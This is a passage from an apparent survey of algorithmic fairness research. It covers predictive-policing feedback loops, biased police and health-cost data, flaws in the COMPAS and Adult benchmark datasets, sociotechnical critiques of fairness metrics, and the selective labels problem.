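The ratio of records kept from A to records kept from B is λ_A to λ_B, the rates at which patrols find crime in each area, however the department divides its patrols. For example, if A gets 900 of 1,000 patrols and both rates are 10%, officers find 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. The department keeps 10% of the records from A and 90% of those from B, which leaves nine from each.

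Ensign and colleagues tested this with the Oakland data. Their urn model started with 609 records for the area with the most drug incidents and 379 for the area with the second most. The survey-based estimates of daily drug incidents were much closer, at 3.69 and 2.82, so the first area should have received 57% of the patrols. The uncorrected urn eventually assigned it every patrol, while the corrected one settled near 57%. Filtering PredPol's input data in the same way also moved its forecasts towards the right ratio, though they remained noisy.

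Crimes that residents report weaken the loop, because reports come from both neighbourhoods wherever the officer is. If reports and police finds count equally, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the first Oakland area about 60% of patrols instead of the correct 57%. This error is far smaller than in the runaway result, but the calculation assumes that residents of both areas report crime in proportion to how much occurs. They acknowledged that real reporting is uneven and that their correction might therefore fail. The correction adjusts for where officers went and cannot repair label bias, such as officers in one area recording behaviour that officers elsewhere ignore.

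### Police records from periods of unlawful practice

Some police records are false or come from unlawful stops, regardless of where police patrol. In *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions*, Richardson, Schultz and Crawford (2019) looked for such records in the data behind predictive policing systems. Data specialists use "dirty data" to mean missing, wrong or inconsistently formatted entries. Richardson and colleagues widened the term to include data shaped by corrupt, biased or unlawful policing, such as arrests based on planted evidence and manipulated crime statistics.

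"Dirty Data, Bad Predictions" (2019) identified 13 US jurisdictions that had used or developed predictive policing while their police were under government investigation or court-monitored reform. It compared the dates of the unlawful practices with those of the predictive systems and found that in nine jurisdictions, data from the unlawful period were available to train or inform the system. The evidence on the other four was inconclusive.

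Chicago offered the strongest link between unlawful policing and the data used to score people. In 2015 the American Civil Liberties Union of Illinois concluded that many of the city's police stops were unlawful and that the stops fell disproportionately on Black residents. A federal investigation later found unconstitutional use of force and cases in which video contradicted officers' reports. During the same years the department used its Strategic Subject List, which ranked people by their risk of being involved in a shooting, as victim or offender. Most of the inputs came from arrest records, which include people who were never convicted. The list released in 2017 had 398,684 names, and 56% of Black men under 30 in Chicago had a score.

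The research organisation RAND evaluated an early version of the list and found that it did not reduce gun violence. People on it were 50% more likely than similar people to have at least one recorded street stop in the following year. More stops can lead to more arrests, and prior arrests were among the inputs to the score, so feedback could affect individuals as well as neighbourhoods.

PredPol argues that it relies mainly on crimes that victims report, which leave less room for officers' bias. Richardson and colleagues replied that officers still decide what to record as a crime and how to classify it. The Los Angeles police, for example, recorded about 14,000 serious assaults as minor offences between 2005 and 2012. The department had begun working with PredPol before the error came to light, though no evidence shows whether the software used those records. Victims also report fewer than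 half of violent crimes, and people who trust the police less may be less likely to report them. Whether calls to the police are racially biased overall remained unresolved.

The count of nine jurisdictions measures the risk that tainted data affected forecasts. Richardson and colleagues could show that such data were available, but departments and vendors disclosed too little to establish how much entered each system or changed its forecasts. Computing a metric on the records would not have settled this either, because an arrest based on planted drugs looks the same in a database as a genuine one.

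### Health costs as a stand-in for need

The clearest evidence about a system in use came from health care. Many US hospitals and insurers run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Because places are expensive, they use commercial software to choose patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined a widely used product at a large academic hospital. They had risk scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015, along with insurance claims, diagnoses and laboratory results.

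The hospital wanted to know who would need the most care, but the software predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year. It did not use race as an input. A score above the 97th percentile automatically identified a patient for the programme, and a score above the 55th prompted a doctor to consider enrolling the patient.

The score was well calibrated as a forecast of cost. Among patients with the median score, care went on to cost an average of $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, anaemia and kidney failure than White patients with the same score.

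Both findings can hold because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. For the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' care cost $1,801 less per year on average. Suppose each condition leads to $2,000 of care for a White patient and $1,600 for a Black patient. A White patient with four conditions and a Black patient with five will both cost $8,000. A perfect forecast of cost gives them the same score, although the Black patient is sicker. Every patient in the sample had insurance. Obermeyer and colleagues suggested several reasons for the lower spending, including barriers linked to poverty, mistrust of the health system and doctors' bias.

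To estimate the effect on selection, they simulated a fairer ranking. They replaced healthier White patients just above the cutoff for automatic selection with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the cutoff were equally ill. This raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual number of conditions, which would not be known when making a real forecast.

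In a separate experiment, Obermeyer and colleagues tested what a new label could achieve. They trained three models in the same way, each on a different label, and examined the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

| Label the model predicts | Black share of top 3% | Share of all costs in top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
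| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients, without a fairness constraint or the use of race. Doctors' judgement had a much smaller effect: 19.2% of patients enrolled in the programme were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

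The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients across the country. At equal risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. When the manufacturer and the researchers tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758. When the article appeared, the manufacturer planned to include the improvements in a future version, so these test results do not measure how many more Black patients received help.

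The cost records accurately described unequal spending, but the software's label treated low spending as low need. Standard fairness metrics would have missed this error or suggested the opposite bias. The scores were calibrated for cost. Black patients made up about 12% of the sample but 17.7% of those selected automatically, so a demographic parity check would have suggested that the software favoured them, and enforcing parity would have reduced their share. Obermeyer and colleagues exposed the problem by testing calibration against health instead of cost.

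Obermeyer and colleagues concluded that label biases are fixable, and their case supports this where a better measure exists. But diagnoses also depend on seeing a doctor, so a count of chronic conditions can understate illness among people with poor access to care. The laboratory results matter here because they depend less on how thoroughly a doctor recorded each illness. A new label also doesn't end the unequal treatment, but only prevents the software from denying patients extra help because of it.

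### COMPAS as a benchmark

After the dispute over COMPAS, the dataset ProPublica had compiled became one of the most popular for testing new fairness methods. Hardly anyone checked how ProPublica had built it until Barenstein (2019) plotted the defendants by COMPAS assessment date in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*.

ProPublica wanted to know which defendants reoffended within two years, and followed their records to the end of March 2016. Anyone assessed after 1 April 2014 had less than two years of follow-up and should have been left out. ProPublica removed these people if they had no new offence but kept them if they did. Its file of 7,214 people therefore included 998 repeat offenders who should have been left out. This raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2%, Barenstein's corrected figure, to 45.1%.

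The file kept too many repeat offenders, which affected some metrics more than others. The false positive rate uses only people who did not reoffend, so it did not change, and the false negative rate barely changed. ProPublica's main comparison therefore still holds. But the file overstates precision, the measure on which COMPAS's maker relied. Chouldechova's proof that the metrics conflict holds whenever base rates are unequal, but base rates calculated from this file are too high.

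Correcting the dates still leaves a file of arrests. Bao, Zhou and colleagues, in *It's COMPASlicated* (2021), a critique by computer scientists and criminal justice researchers, described further problems with COMPAS and similar datasets:

- The label records rearrest, which depends on where police patrol as well as on what people do.
- The two-year window includes arrests after a defendant's case has closed, although the score was meant to inform decisions before trial.
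- Researchers can observe rearrest only for people who were not in jail. If judges detain one group more readily, the people left in the data are not comparable, which is a case of selective labels.
- The race field is unreliable. The COMPAS file treats "Hispanic" as a race, and a study of other criminal justice data found that officers recorded the race of the same person inconsistently.

A fairness metric calculated from arrest records cannot separate distortions in those records from real differences in offending, and no complete record of offending exists to check them against. Some criminologists add self-reported offences, which improves the measurement but leaves it incomplete.

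Bao and colleagues also found papers whose experiments made no sense in a courtroom. Some treated "high risk" as the outcome a defendant would want because it is the positive label in the dataset. They attributed the dataset's popularity partly to the pace of computer science conferences, where authors may have less than a week to answer reviewers and using a familiar public dataset is the quickest way to add an experiment. They advised against using criminal justice data as a general test of fairness methods and recommended well-designed simulations instead.

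Researchers only partly followed this advice. The survey *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) credited COMPAS with drawing attention to fairness but saw several limits to its continued use as a benchmark. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) accepted the criticisms but still used COMPAS to compare its method with an earlier one tested on the same data. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) also used it, as a real-world case study.

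Later work found another reason to distrust results from such benchmarks. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) reports that individual models trained on COMPAS data had radically different error rates for each group, depending on chance variation in training. Combining many models reduced the gap in false positive rates to between 1.8 and 3 percentage points, well below what much of the literature had reported. Some of the apparent unfairness in earlier experiments, and perhaps some of the apparent success in removing it, therefore came from the choice of training run. This result concerns new models trained on the data and does not show that the COMPAS tool itself is fair.

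### The Adult dataset and the $50,000 threshold

The Adult dataset comes from a much better data-collection process. It has 48,842 rows from a 1994 survey by the US Census Bureau, and by 2021 more than 300 papers on fairness had used it. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) wanted to know how much those papers' results depended on the dataset's $50,000 income threshold. The public file does not give exact incomes, so they used the original survey to rebuild a slightly larger version that does.

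In 1994 the median income was $26,000. About 24% of people earned more than $50,000, but only 12% of Black people and 11% of women did. A model that predicted no woman earned more than $50,000 would therefore be right for about 89% of women. This helps explain why a standard model was more accurate for women (92.7%) and Black people (91.4%) than overall (85%). Models often do worse for disadvantaged groups, so this is an unusual dataset for studying the problem.

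Ding and colleagues then moved the threshold between $6,000 and about $70,000 and repeated common experiments. Both the size of the gaps between groups and the conflicts between metrics changed. Enforcing demographic parity reduced accuracy considerably more near $25,000 than near $50,000. The small loss of accuracy that Kamiran and Calders reported on US census incomes may therefore be partly due to the choice of threshold. Nobody could have discovered this by computing metrics on the public file, because it records only whether each person's income was above $50,000.

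As a replacement, Ding and colleagues released datasets from a larger census survey, covering every US state from 2014 to 2018 and including tasks such as predicting employment and health coverage. Results varied widely by state. One method of changing the training data reduced the racial gap in selection rates by 10 percentage points in some states and by almost nothing in others. Adjusting thresholds to achieve parity reduced accuracy by less than 1% in some states and by nearly 5% in others. A model that met demographic parity in the state where it was trained could violate it in other states, but parity achieved on 2014 data lasted through 2018.

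More data did not close the gaps. In the rebuilt 1994 dataset, with about 50,000 people, a model correctly identified 58.0% of White high earners (those earning more than $50,000) and 46.5% of Black high earners. In the 2018 data, with 1.6 million people, the figures were 66.5% and 51.7%, so the difference grew from 11.5 to 14.8 percentage points. The comparison is imperfect because earning more than $50,000 was more common by 2018, when about 37% of people in the dataset did. Ding and colleagues attributed the gap mainly to social inequality that the survey had recorded accurately. Age, education and occupation do not determine income exactly, so even the best model will make mistakes. More records of the same kind cannot remove those mistakes, and someone has to decide how to distribute the mistakes between groups.

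## 2018 to 2019: the sociotechnical critique

Some researchers traced the faults in particular records. In 2018 and 2019, several lawyers, social scientists and computer scientists argued more generally that fairness research examined too small a part of the systems it was meant to make fair.

The sociotechnical critique had forerunners, including Friedman and Nissenbaum's 1996 classification of bias. In *Where fairness fails*, Hoffmann (2019) recalls their opening example, airline reservation software that favoured some airlines over others.

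Two decades later, *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (Barocas and Selbst, 2015) applied the question of how data are produced to American discrimination law. The testimony, given to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces the law on job discrimination, describes an employer who uses past staff records to find "good" applicants. The employer must first define "good" as something measurable. If its managers used to reject graduates of women's colleges, a model trained on their decisions can learn to do the same. The records may also lack the detail needed to judge some people well. For example, a university's reputation is a poor guide to the skills of a capable applicant who didn't attend a famous one, and the employer would have to pay for better information.

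Accurate models can also be unfair. The company Evolv found that the distance between home and work was one of the best predictors of whether an employee would quit. It dropped this factor because residential segregation ties distance to race, but other companies used it. In *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, Barocas and Selbst (2016) argued that existing law could deal with inaccurate models more easily than accurate ones, since an employer can defend a practice that predicts something relevant to the job. They concluded that eliminating prejudice would not be enough, and that the meanings of "discrimination" and "fairness" needed to be re-examined.

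### Three frames and the abstraction error

Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, extended the criticism to the methods of computer science. Two of the five, Friedler and Venkatasubramanian, had helped invent the disparate impact repair, so this was partly self-criticism. They called most individual papers in the field excellent on their own terms but objected to the field's general method.

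That method depends on abstraction. Programmers describe a component by its inputs, its outputs and the relation between them, and ignore everything else. They can then reuse the component without knowing where its inputs came from or what people do with its outputs. Selbst and colleagues distinguished three frames that differ in how much of the world the analysis covers.

Their main example is the hearing at which a US judge decides whether a defendant goes free until trial, with or without bail, or stays in jail. Many courts give the judge a score that estimates how likely the defendant is to miss a court date.

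- The algorithmic frame takes the features and labels as given. A developer asks how well the model predicts missed court dates in new cases. Nobody can even define fairness here, because the only goal is to match features to labels.
- The data frame opens the inputs and outputs to question. A developer can add information about race and ask whether the features, labels or errors put one group at a disadvantage. Reweighing and the disparate impact repair belong here.
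- The sociotechnical frame adds the people and institutions that act on the score. The outcome to examine is now who stays in jail.

Selbst and colleagues argued that fairness and justice are properties of social and legal systems, such as criminal justice or employment. A risk score is only one part of such a system. In their view, calling the score fair without considering the court that uses it applies the idea of fairness to the wrong kind of thing, a mistake they termed an "abstraction error".

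### Five traps in a pretrial tool

Selbst and colleagues described five traps that follow from this error and proposed a remedy for each, drawn from science and technology studies, the social science of how people make and use technology.

The framing trap is the failure to model the whole system in which fairness is supposed to hold. In most places a defendant's risk score is only a recommendation, and judges do not follow it consistently. Suppose a tool scores 1,000 defendants from each of two groups from 1 to 10 and recommends jail at 6 or above. It recommends jail for 300 people in each group, and its developer guarantees equal treatment on that basis. If judges jail only defendants who score 8 or above, they jail 150 people from group A and 90 from group B.

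| What the judge does | Jailed, group A | Jailed, group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows every recommendation | 300 | 300 | 0 points |
| Jails only people who score 8 or above | 150 | 90 | 6 points |
| Follows every recommendation for A, but releases a third of those flagged in B | 300 | 200 | 10 points |

The judge who uses a cutoff of 8 applies the same rule to everyone, but the developer's guarantee held only at a cutoff of 6. The judge who makes more exceptions for group B voids the guarantee altogether, because no property of the scores limits how large the gap can become. This reasoning proves that a guarantee can fail, but studies of actual judges are needed to show how often it does.

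The remedy is what the sociologist John Law calls heterogeneous engineering, or planning for the technical parts and the people together. A mobile phone, for instance, is useless without network operators, regulators and standards bodies. Selbst and colleagues advise drawing the system's boundary around at least one technical element and at least one social element, such as an institution, a legal requirement or a possible human action. For the pretrial tool, a developer could include a model of how judges respond to scores and apply the fairness criterion to the decision to jail or release a defendant.

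A developer falls into the portability trap by moving a tool to a setting where its assumptions no longer hold. Computer scientists prize reusable code, and the same method for yes-or-no predictions will run on both job applications and bail hearings. But the assumption that two groups are alike in the relevant respect may be reasonable for one employer's applicants and wrong for defendants in one county. Even two courts may have different fairness concerns. Statistical techniques for adapting a model to a new setting don't solve this problem, because they represent the new setting only as a change in the distribution of features and labels.

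The remedy here comes from the anthropologist Madeleine Akrich, who studied light bulbs and generators that were designed in France and failed in West Africa. The engineers had not considered how villagers would share a generator or meter and pay for electricity. Akrich called such built-in expectations about use "scripts". Selbst and colleagues want developers to write down these scripts, along with the intended uses and limits of their code, and to assume that an off-the-shelf "fair" algorithm may need changes for a new court or may not suit it at all.

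The formalism trap is the belief that a mathematical definition can capture everything fairness means. Mathematics cannot determine which of two conflicting metrics to satisfy, because that choice depends on the consequences of each error. When an employer screens résumés, a false positive leads to an extra interview, while a false negative ends someone's candidacy. When a court decides whether to release someone before trial, a false positive can keep that person in jail.

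There may be no adequate fairness metric. Firing someone because of their race is illegal, while firing the same person for another reason may be lawful, even though the outcome is the same. What counts as wrongful discrimination also varies with the setting, and citizens change it through courts, legislation and campaigns. A developer who writes one definition into code therefore takes a side in a political dispute, perhaps without anyone noticing.

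Selbst and colleagues still saw a role for mathematics in developers' work. They drew on Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker's history of how competing versions of a technology give way to one. Different groups want the technology to solve different problems, and one version may prevail because its backers are powerful. Sometimes people just declare the problem solved, as when developers call a system fair because it satisfies a formula. To avoid this, Selbst and colleagues wanted developers to keep several definitions of fairness open and listen to people who usually have no say, including defendants. A defence lawyer could also challenge a score before the judge if the model were understandable and there were a formal procedure for doing so.

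The ripple effect trap is the failure to foresee how a tool will change the institution that adopts it. Judges may defer to a risk score because it looks rigorous, or resent a private company's influence over their work. Seeing the score every day may also lead them to give more weight to the risk of a new offence than to purposes of punishment that the score doesn't measure, such as rehabilitation and deterrence.

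Some of these effects follow known patterns. When two otherwise identical hospitals introduced CT scanners, radiologists and technicians used the machines in an existing struggle over who had authority to interpret results. People also change their behaviour when someone measures it. The COMPAS questionnaire asked how many of a defendant's friends had been arrested, and a defendant who knows the purpose of the question has a reason to lie. Selbst and colleagues recommend pilot studies and planning for political change, since a county might adopt a tool to release more people, then elect a government that uses it to keep people in jail.

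Finally, the solutionism trap is the assumption that the answer must involve technology. A developer who starts with a model and gradually adds context never has a reason to ask whether to build one. Selbst and colleagues thought that no amount of added context would be enough when people are still fighting over what fairness requires or when the system is too complex to model.

They recommend that researchers first ask whether a tool is appropriate, comparing it with the human decisions it would replace and with other policies, such as releasing people accused of non-violent offences by default. Researchers do not always have a choice, as in Pennsylvania, where the law required a risk assessment for sentencing. If a tool is appropriate or legally required, researchers should then work through the remaining traps in reverse order, from ripple effect to framing, and publish what they find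 as limits on their results.

### Which parts concern data and which concern use

Later accounts of the traps often treat the production of data and the use of a finished tool as one subject. Selbst and colleagues discussed both but wrote much more about how tools are used.

| Trap | Questions about how data are produced | Questions about how people use the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | Who chose the features and labels, and what data could they get? | How do judges respond to the score? |
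| Portability | Do the assumptions about measurement hold in the new place? | Does the new court work in the same way? |
| Formalism | None of its own | Which meaning of fairness applies, and who can contest a decision? |
| Ripple effect | Do defendants change their answers once a tool scores them? | Does the tool change judges' aims or authority? |
| Solutionism | How do officers, prosecutors and judges shape the records? | Should the court use a tool at all? |

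They observed that developers often make basic choices about data implicitly, as "accidents of opportunity and access to data". They asked whether the recorded outcome is the one that matters, since missing a court date may in practice be a sign of poverty. They also wanted to know, before anyone builds a tool, how arresting officers, prosecutors and judges introduce bias into decisions and records.

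Studying how a tool is used requires different work from studying how its data are produced. A good model of a judge's behavior does not correct an arrest record, and a judge with accurate records can still make exceptions for one group. Selbst and colleagues explained in some detail how to study a tool in use. To study how data are produced, they mostly recommended working with people who know the setting. They offered no equivalent of the drug survey or laboratory results that other researchers had used to check police and hospital records.

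### Three parallel critiques

A year earlier, in *The Myth in the Methodology*, Green and Hu (2018) had made a similar argument about the definitions of fairness. They began with Dwork and colleagues' individual fairness, which requires treating similar people similarly. Almost everyone can agree to this, they wrote, because "similar" leaves room for nearly any disagreement about what fairness demands.

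Sociotechnical critics object that group metrics only compare groups. A tool that wrongly flagged 40% of harmless defendants in each group would have equal false positive rates, but everyone it wrongly flagged would still have grounds for complaint, however the other group was treated. Comparing rates also doesn't show whether the tool serves a just purpose.

Green and Hu also disputed a common reading of the proofs by Chouldechova and by Kleinberg and colleagues as showing the "impossibility of fairness". The proofs rule out certain combinations of statistical measures. Green and Hu argued that calling this impossibility encourages people to treat every choice as equally legitimate, when the proofs show only that there are no easy answers.

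They also consider a case in which the data are accurate. Suppose Black defendants do reoffend more often because of segregation, police brutality and poor public services. A calibrated score would then be accurate, but judges who used it would punish people for having lived under those conditions. If reforms later reduced reoffending in Black communities, a model trained on older cases would still give their members scores that were too high.

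The sharpest attack came in December 2018 from Julia Powles and Helen Nissenbaum, co-author of the 1996 classification, in their essay "The Seductive Diversion of 'Solving' Bias in Artificial Intelligence". Weinberg (2022) sets out their three objections in *Rethinking Fairness*, a survey of critiques. The first is that treating bias as a computational problem hides its social causes. The second is that fixing bias can do harm, since face recognition that works better on women of colour also makes them easier to monitor. The third is that the effort distracts from larger questions, such as the imbalance between the burdens automated systems place on society and what their owners gain.

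Raicu's reply, *False Dilemmas*, appeared within weeks and compared the essay to telling firefighters to leave burning houses and think about urban planning. Raicu argued that courts, employers and welfare agencies were already using biased tools, so somebody had to make them less harmful, and that some of the people doing this work also argued against using the tools at all. Raicu also doubted that bias had crowded out other concerns, because a recent call for proposals from the US National Science Foundation and the Partnership on AI had listed it as one of seven topics.

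Raicu's argument is persuasive for a tool that will stay in use whatever researchers do. It does not resolve the face recognition example, where repairing the system can increase the harm. Whether to repair a system therefore depends on its purpose, which researchers cannot determine by measuring its bias.

In her article, Hoffmann criticized the idea of bad data. She argued that fairness research had inherited three weaknesses from American anti-discrimination law, one of which is the search for a culprit. Courts looked for a blameworthy person and a direct causal link to the harm, so they could not address wider social conditions. Researchers who reject the idea of a prejudiced programmer often blame "bad data" or a "bad algorithm" instead, and can still treat the social order that produced the data as outside their responsibility.

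Another weakness is considering only one characteristic at a time. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw had shown how this failed Black women who sued employers. Courts compared them with Black men in claims about race and with white women in claims about sex, so neither comparison captured discrimination specific to Black women. Hoffmann thought that checking a metric on many combined subgroups was an improvement, but that it still took the categories as given and looked only for disadvantage, not for how institutions produce advantages for other people.

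The last weakness is a narrow focus on rights, opportunities and resources. Search results that degrade Black girls are an attack on their dignity, and changing how a system distributes loans or jobs does not address that harm. Even where distribution is the issue, equal error rates can have unequal effects, because a richer person has more time and money to contest a mistake.

Hoffmann confined her argument to the United States and said that rights and resources could still be part of future solutions. She offered no procedure for developers to follow and denied that changing code or data collection could provide an easy solution. Her article is therefore more useful for judging whether an explanation of bias stops too early than for deciding what to do on a project.

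### How the critique widened

Weinberg's survey covers 58 sources from 2015 to 2021 and sorts their objections into nine themes. Four continue the arguments of 2018 and 2019: how researchers define fairness, how they choose the problem to solve, how abstraction removes context, and how little they study long-term effects. The choice of problem matters even when a system scores well on a fairness metric. For example, a ride-hailing company could pay drivers in every protected group similar wages while its algorithm holds down pay for all of them.

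The other themes concern race, power and consent:

- Researchers treat racial categories as natural and interchangeable, although societies created them as part of a hierarchy.
- Companies use voluntary work on fairness to head off legal limits on their products.
- The people whom a system affects rarely help to design it. One author whom Weinberg cites would give them a veto.
- Data collection can rely on surveillance and on poorly protected workers who label the data.
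- Including marginalised people in a dataset can expose them to more harm, a problem Weinberg discusses as "predatory inclusion". In one case, people collected videos by transgender YouTubers without their knowledge to train face recognition.

Weinberg selected only works that present themselves as critiques, so the survey shows the range of objections but not how many researchers share them. It also shows that the critics disagree about data collection. Green and Hu had called for much more of it, because so many papers relied on the COMPAS and Adult datasets. Critics who warn of predatory inclusion see a danger in collecting more data, at least when the data come from people whom the police or the state already watch closely.

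They also differ over what counts as a better use of machine learning. Green and Hu praised a machine-learning study of New York's stop-and-frisk policy, under which police stopped and searched people in the street. The study found racial discrimination and many stops without reasonable suspicion, and it proposed simple rules to help officers stop only people likely to have a weapon. Weinberg objected that such rules might make the police look more legitimate without changing the laws and poverty behind the stops.

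### Whether metrics are useless or insufficient

The arguments of 2018 and 2019 support the weaker conclusion that metrics are insufficient. Green and Hu called both the individual and the statistical approach necessary, though neither is enough alone. The judge example itself depends on a metric, because an observer can see that the guarantee has failed only by comparing how often judges jail each group. The observer applies that metric to a different decision. Obermeyer and colleagues similarly changed the label in their hospital study, testing calibration against health instead of cost.

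Formal definitions can also help critics. Barocas (2019), in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, urged his audience not to abandon them, because stating a problem mathematically can make explicit the beliefs, values and goals behind a project. A judge who relies on intuition also applies some view of fairness, but one that other people cannot inspect.

The argument that fairness is politically disputed is harder to answer. If people disagree about what fairness requires, a developer who chooses a formula may settle the matter for everyone, and calling the product "fair" may help to sell it. Selbst and colleagues thought some systems are so hard to model that people should put up "heavy resistance" to any new technology in them. This is a reason to reject certain tools, but not measurement itself. Researchers can compute the same metrics on judges' own decisions, and in 2008 Pedreschi and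 colleagues wanted to do this for human decision-makers. Green and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan later made stronger claims about whether to fix the model, the data or the institution.

The critics had blind spots too. In *A Sociotechnical View of Algorithmic Fairness*, Dolata, Feuerriegel and Schwabe (2021) reviewed 310 articles and listed the hidden assumptions on each side. Technical researchers often assumed that a method that worked on old public datasets would work elsewhere, or that a system built from fair parts would be fair. Social critics tended to treat all technical work as one approach, although the methods differ in legally important ways, such as whether they use race at the time of decision. Several legal scholars also idealised human courts, although unfair decisions long predate algorithms. Selbst and colleagues did not, as they described the judgements of judges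 and probation officers as open to bias and wanted any tool compared with them.

### Where to draw the boundary

One objection to the sociotechnical frame is that every model leaves something out. A model of a court that included everything would be as complicated as the court and no easier to understand. The frame also has no rule for when to stop adding context. After adding the judge, a developer could add the prosecutor, the police, the local election and the history of the neighbourhood.

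Selbst and colleagues conceded that abstraction is necessary. They wrote that its benefits would be destroyed if designers included every person and thing connected to a tool, and that designing for every social circumstance is impossible. Their advice to include at least one social element leaves open which element to choose and how many are enough. They accepted that the tension between the usefulness and the dangers of abstraction might never be resolved.

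They asked for disclosure instead of a stopping rule. Developers should state which parts of the system they examined, so that others can see how far a fairness guarantee extends. Developers may adopt a technical solution at any point, provided they report what they found about all five traps. A developer could meet this modest demand and still leave out the element that matters most.

The judge example suggests a stricter test, which is to include anything that could change the guaranteed quantity. Judges pass this test because their choices determine how many people from each group go to jail. Applying the test can require information that nobody has yet, such as how judges will react to a new score, which a pilot study can provide. The test also applies to the records. If the label is rearrest, police patrols belong inside the boundary because they affect every error rate a developer computes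 from that label.

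## 2017 to 2026: putting data collection into the mathematics of fairness

Some technical researchers treated the way records are made as part of the fairness problem. They added terms to their equations for who gets into the data and how often the labels are wrong, while still seeking guarantees that a developer could prove.

### Selective labels

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues showed in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) that machine learning faces a problem when people's past decisions determine which outcomes can be observed, because those outcomes may reveal little about what different decisions would have led to.

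Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups, A and B, apply for a bank loan. The bank accepts 500 from A, of whom 400 repay, and 200 from B, of whom 180 repay. Nobody knows how many of the 500 rejected applicants from A and the 800 from B would have repaid, so any estimate of the repayment rate for all applicants depends on assumptions about the people who were rejected.

| Assumption about rejected applicants | Repayment rate, all of A | Repayment rate, all of B |
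|---|---|---|
| None would have repaid | 40% | 18% |
| They would have repaid half as often as accepted applicants | 60% | 54% |
| They would have repaid as often as accepted applicants | 80% | 90% |
| All would have repaid | 90% | 98% |

Without assumptions, the rate could be anywhere from 40% to 90% for A and from 18% to 98% for B, so either group could be the better risk. The range is wider for B because the bank rejected more of B's applicants.

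The bank's true positive rate, the share it accepted of the people able to repay, is just as uncertain. It could be anything from 44% to 100% for A and from 18% to 100% for B. If the bank leaves rejected applicants out of the calculation, it will get 100% for both groups, because it accepted everyone who remains. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that when a lender measures true positive rates this way, the gap between groups is always zero, however unfair its decisions are.

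Researchers narrow the ranges by adding assumptions. A common one is that, among applicants with the same recorded features, the bank chose whom to accept as if at random. Suppose half of A's applicants have steady incomes and half have irregular ones. The bank accepts 400 people with steady incomes, of whom 340 repay, and 100 with irregular incomes, of whom 60 repay. Each accepted person with a steady income then stands for 500 / 400 = 1.25 applicants, and each with an irregular income stands for 500 / 100 = 5. The estimated number of applicants who would repay is

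340 × 1.25 + 60 × 5 = 725

or 72.5% of the group. Statisticians call this inverse probability weighting.

The calculation works only if every kind of applicant had some chance of acceptance. If the bank had accepted nobody with an irregular income, no weighting could make up for the missing repayment data. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that this assumption is rarely reasonable, because the people whom experts find easiest to turn down never appear in the labelled data.

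The weighting also assumes that the bank chose people using recorded features alone. If loan officers interviewed the people with irregular incomes and accepted the 100 most reliable, 72.5% is too high. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) raises this problem for pretrial release, where unrecorded facts may affect both the judge's decision and the defendant's later conduct. Earlier methods in computer science assumed there were no such facts. When judges see information that is not in the file, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives only a range for the best achievable combinations of fairness and accuracy. It gives a single estimate only under the two assumptions that the weighting needs.

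A model may also be used on a new population before any labels have been collected there. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, estimate its error by multiplying two weights, one for the change in population and one for the labels missing from the original data. If patients of a certain kind are twice as common at the new hospital, and the old hospital tested a quarter of them, each tested patient of that kind counts 2 × 4 = 8 times. The full method combines these weights with a prediction of the model's error for each kind of patient. On intensive-care records, it tracked the model's true error more closely than methods that correct for only one of the two problems.

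### When doctors choose whom to test

Heart medicine shows what can happen when doctors decide whom to test using facts that a model lacks. To confirm a blocked artery, doctors thread a tube into the heart's arteries, a procedure called catheterization, but only in patients they already suspect of having a blockage. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three models on such patients' electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity, to predict who would receive a stent or bypass within ten days.

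Schubert and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Among catheterized patients, the models scored between 0.740 and 0.770. The researchers then applied the models to 65,854 emergency visits after which doctors had ordered neither catheterization nor a stress test. These patients had no artery diagnosis, so the researchers checked who had a major cardiac event within 30 days. The models scored between 0.381 and 0.478, which is worse than guessing.

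Invented figures show how selective testing can reverse the ranking of two groups by risk. Of 1,000 patients with a normal ECG, 100 are ill. Doctors test 80 of them because of their pain or blood results, along with 20 healthy patients. Of 1,000 patients with an abnormal ECG, 300 are ill, and doctors test nearly everyone.

| | Ill among tested patients | Ill among untested patients |
|---|---|---|
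| Normal ECG | 80 of 100 (80%) | 20 of 900 (2%) |
| Abnormal ECG | 270 of 900 (30%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |

A model trained on the tested patients learns that a normal ECG is a sign of danger. Among untested patients, the opposite is true.

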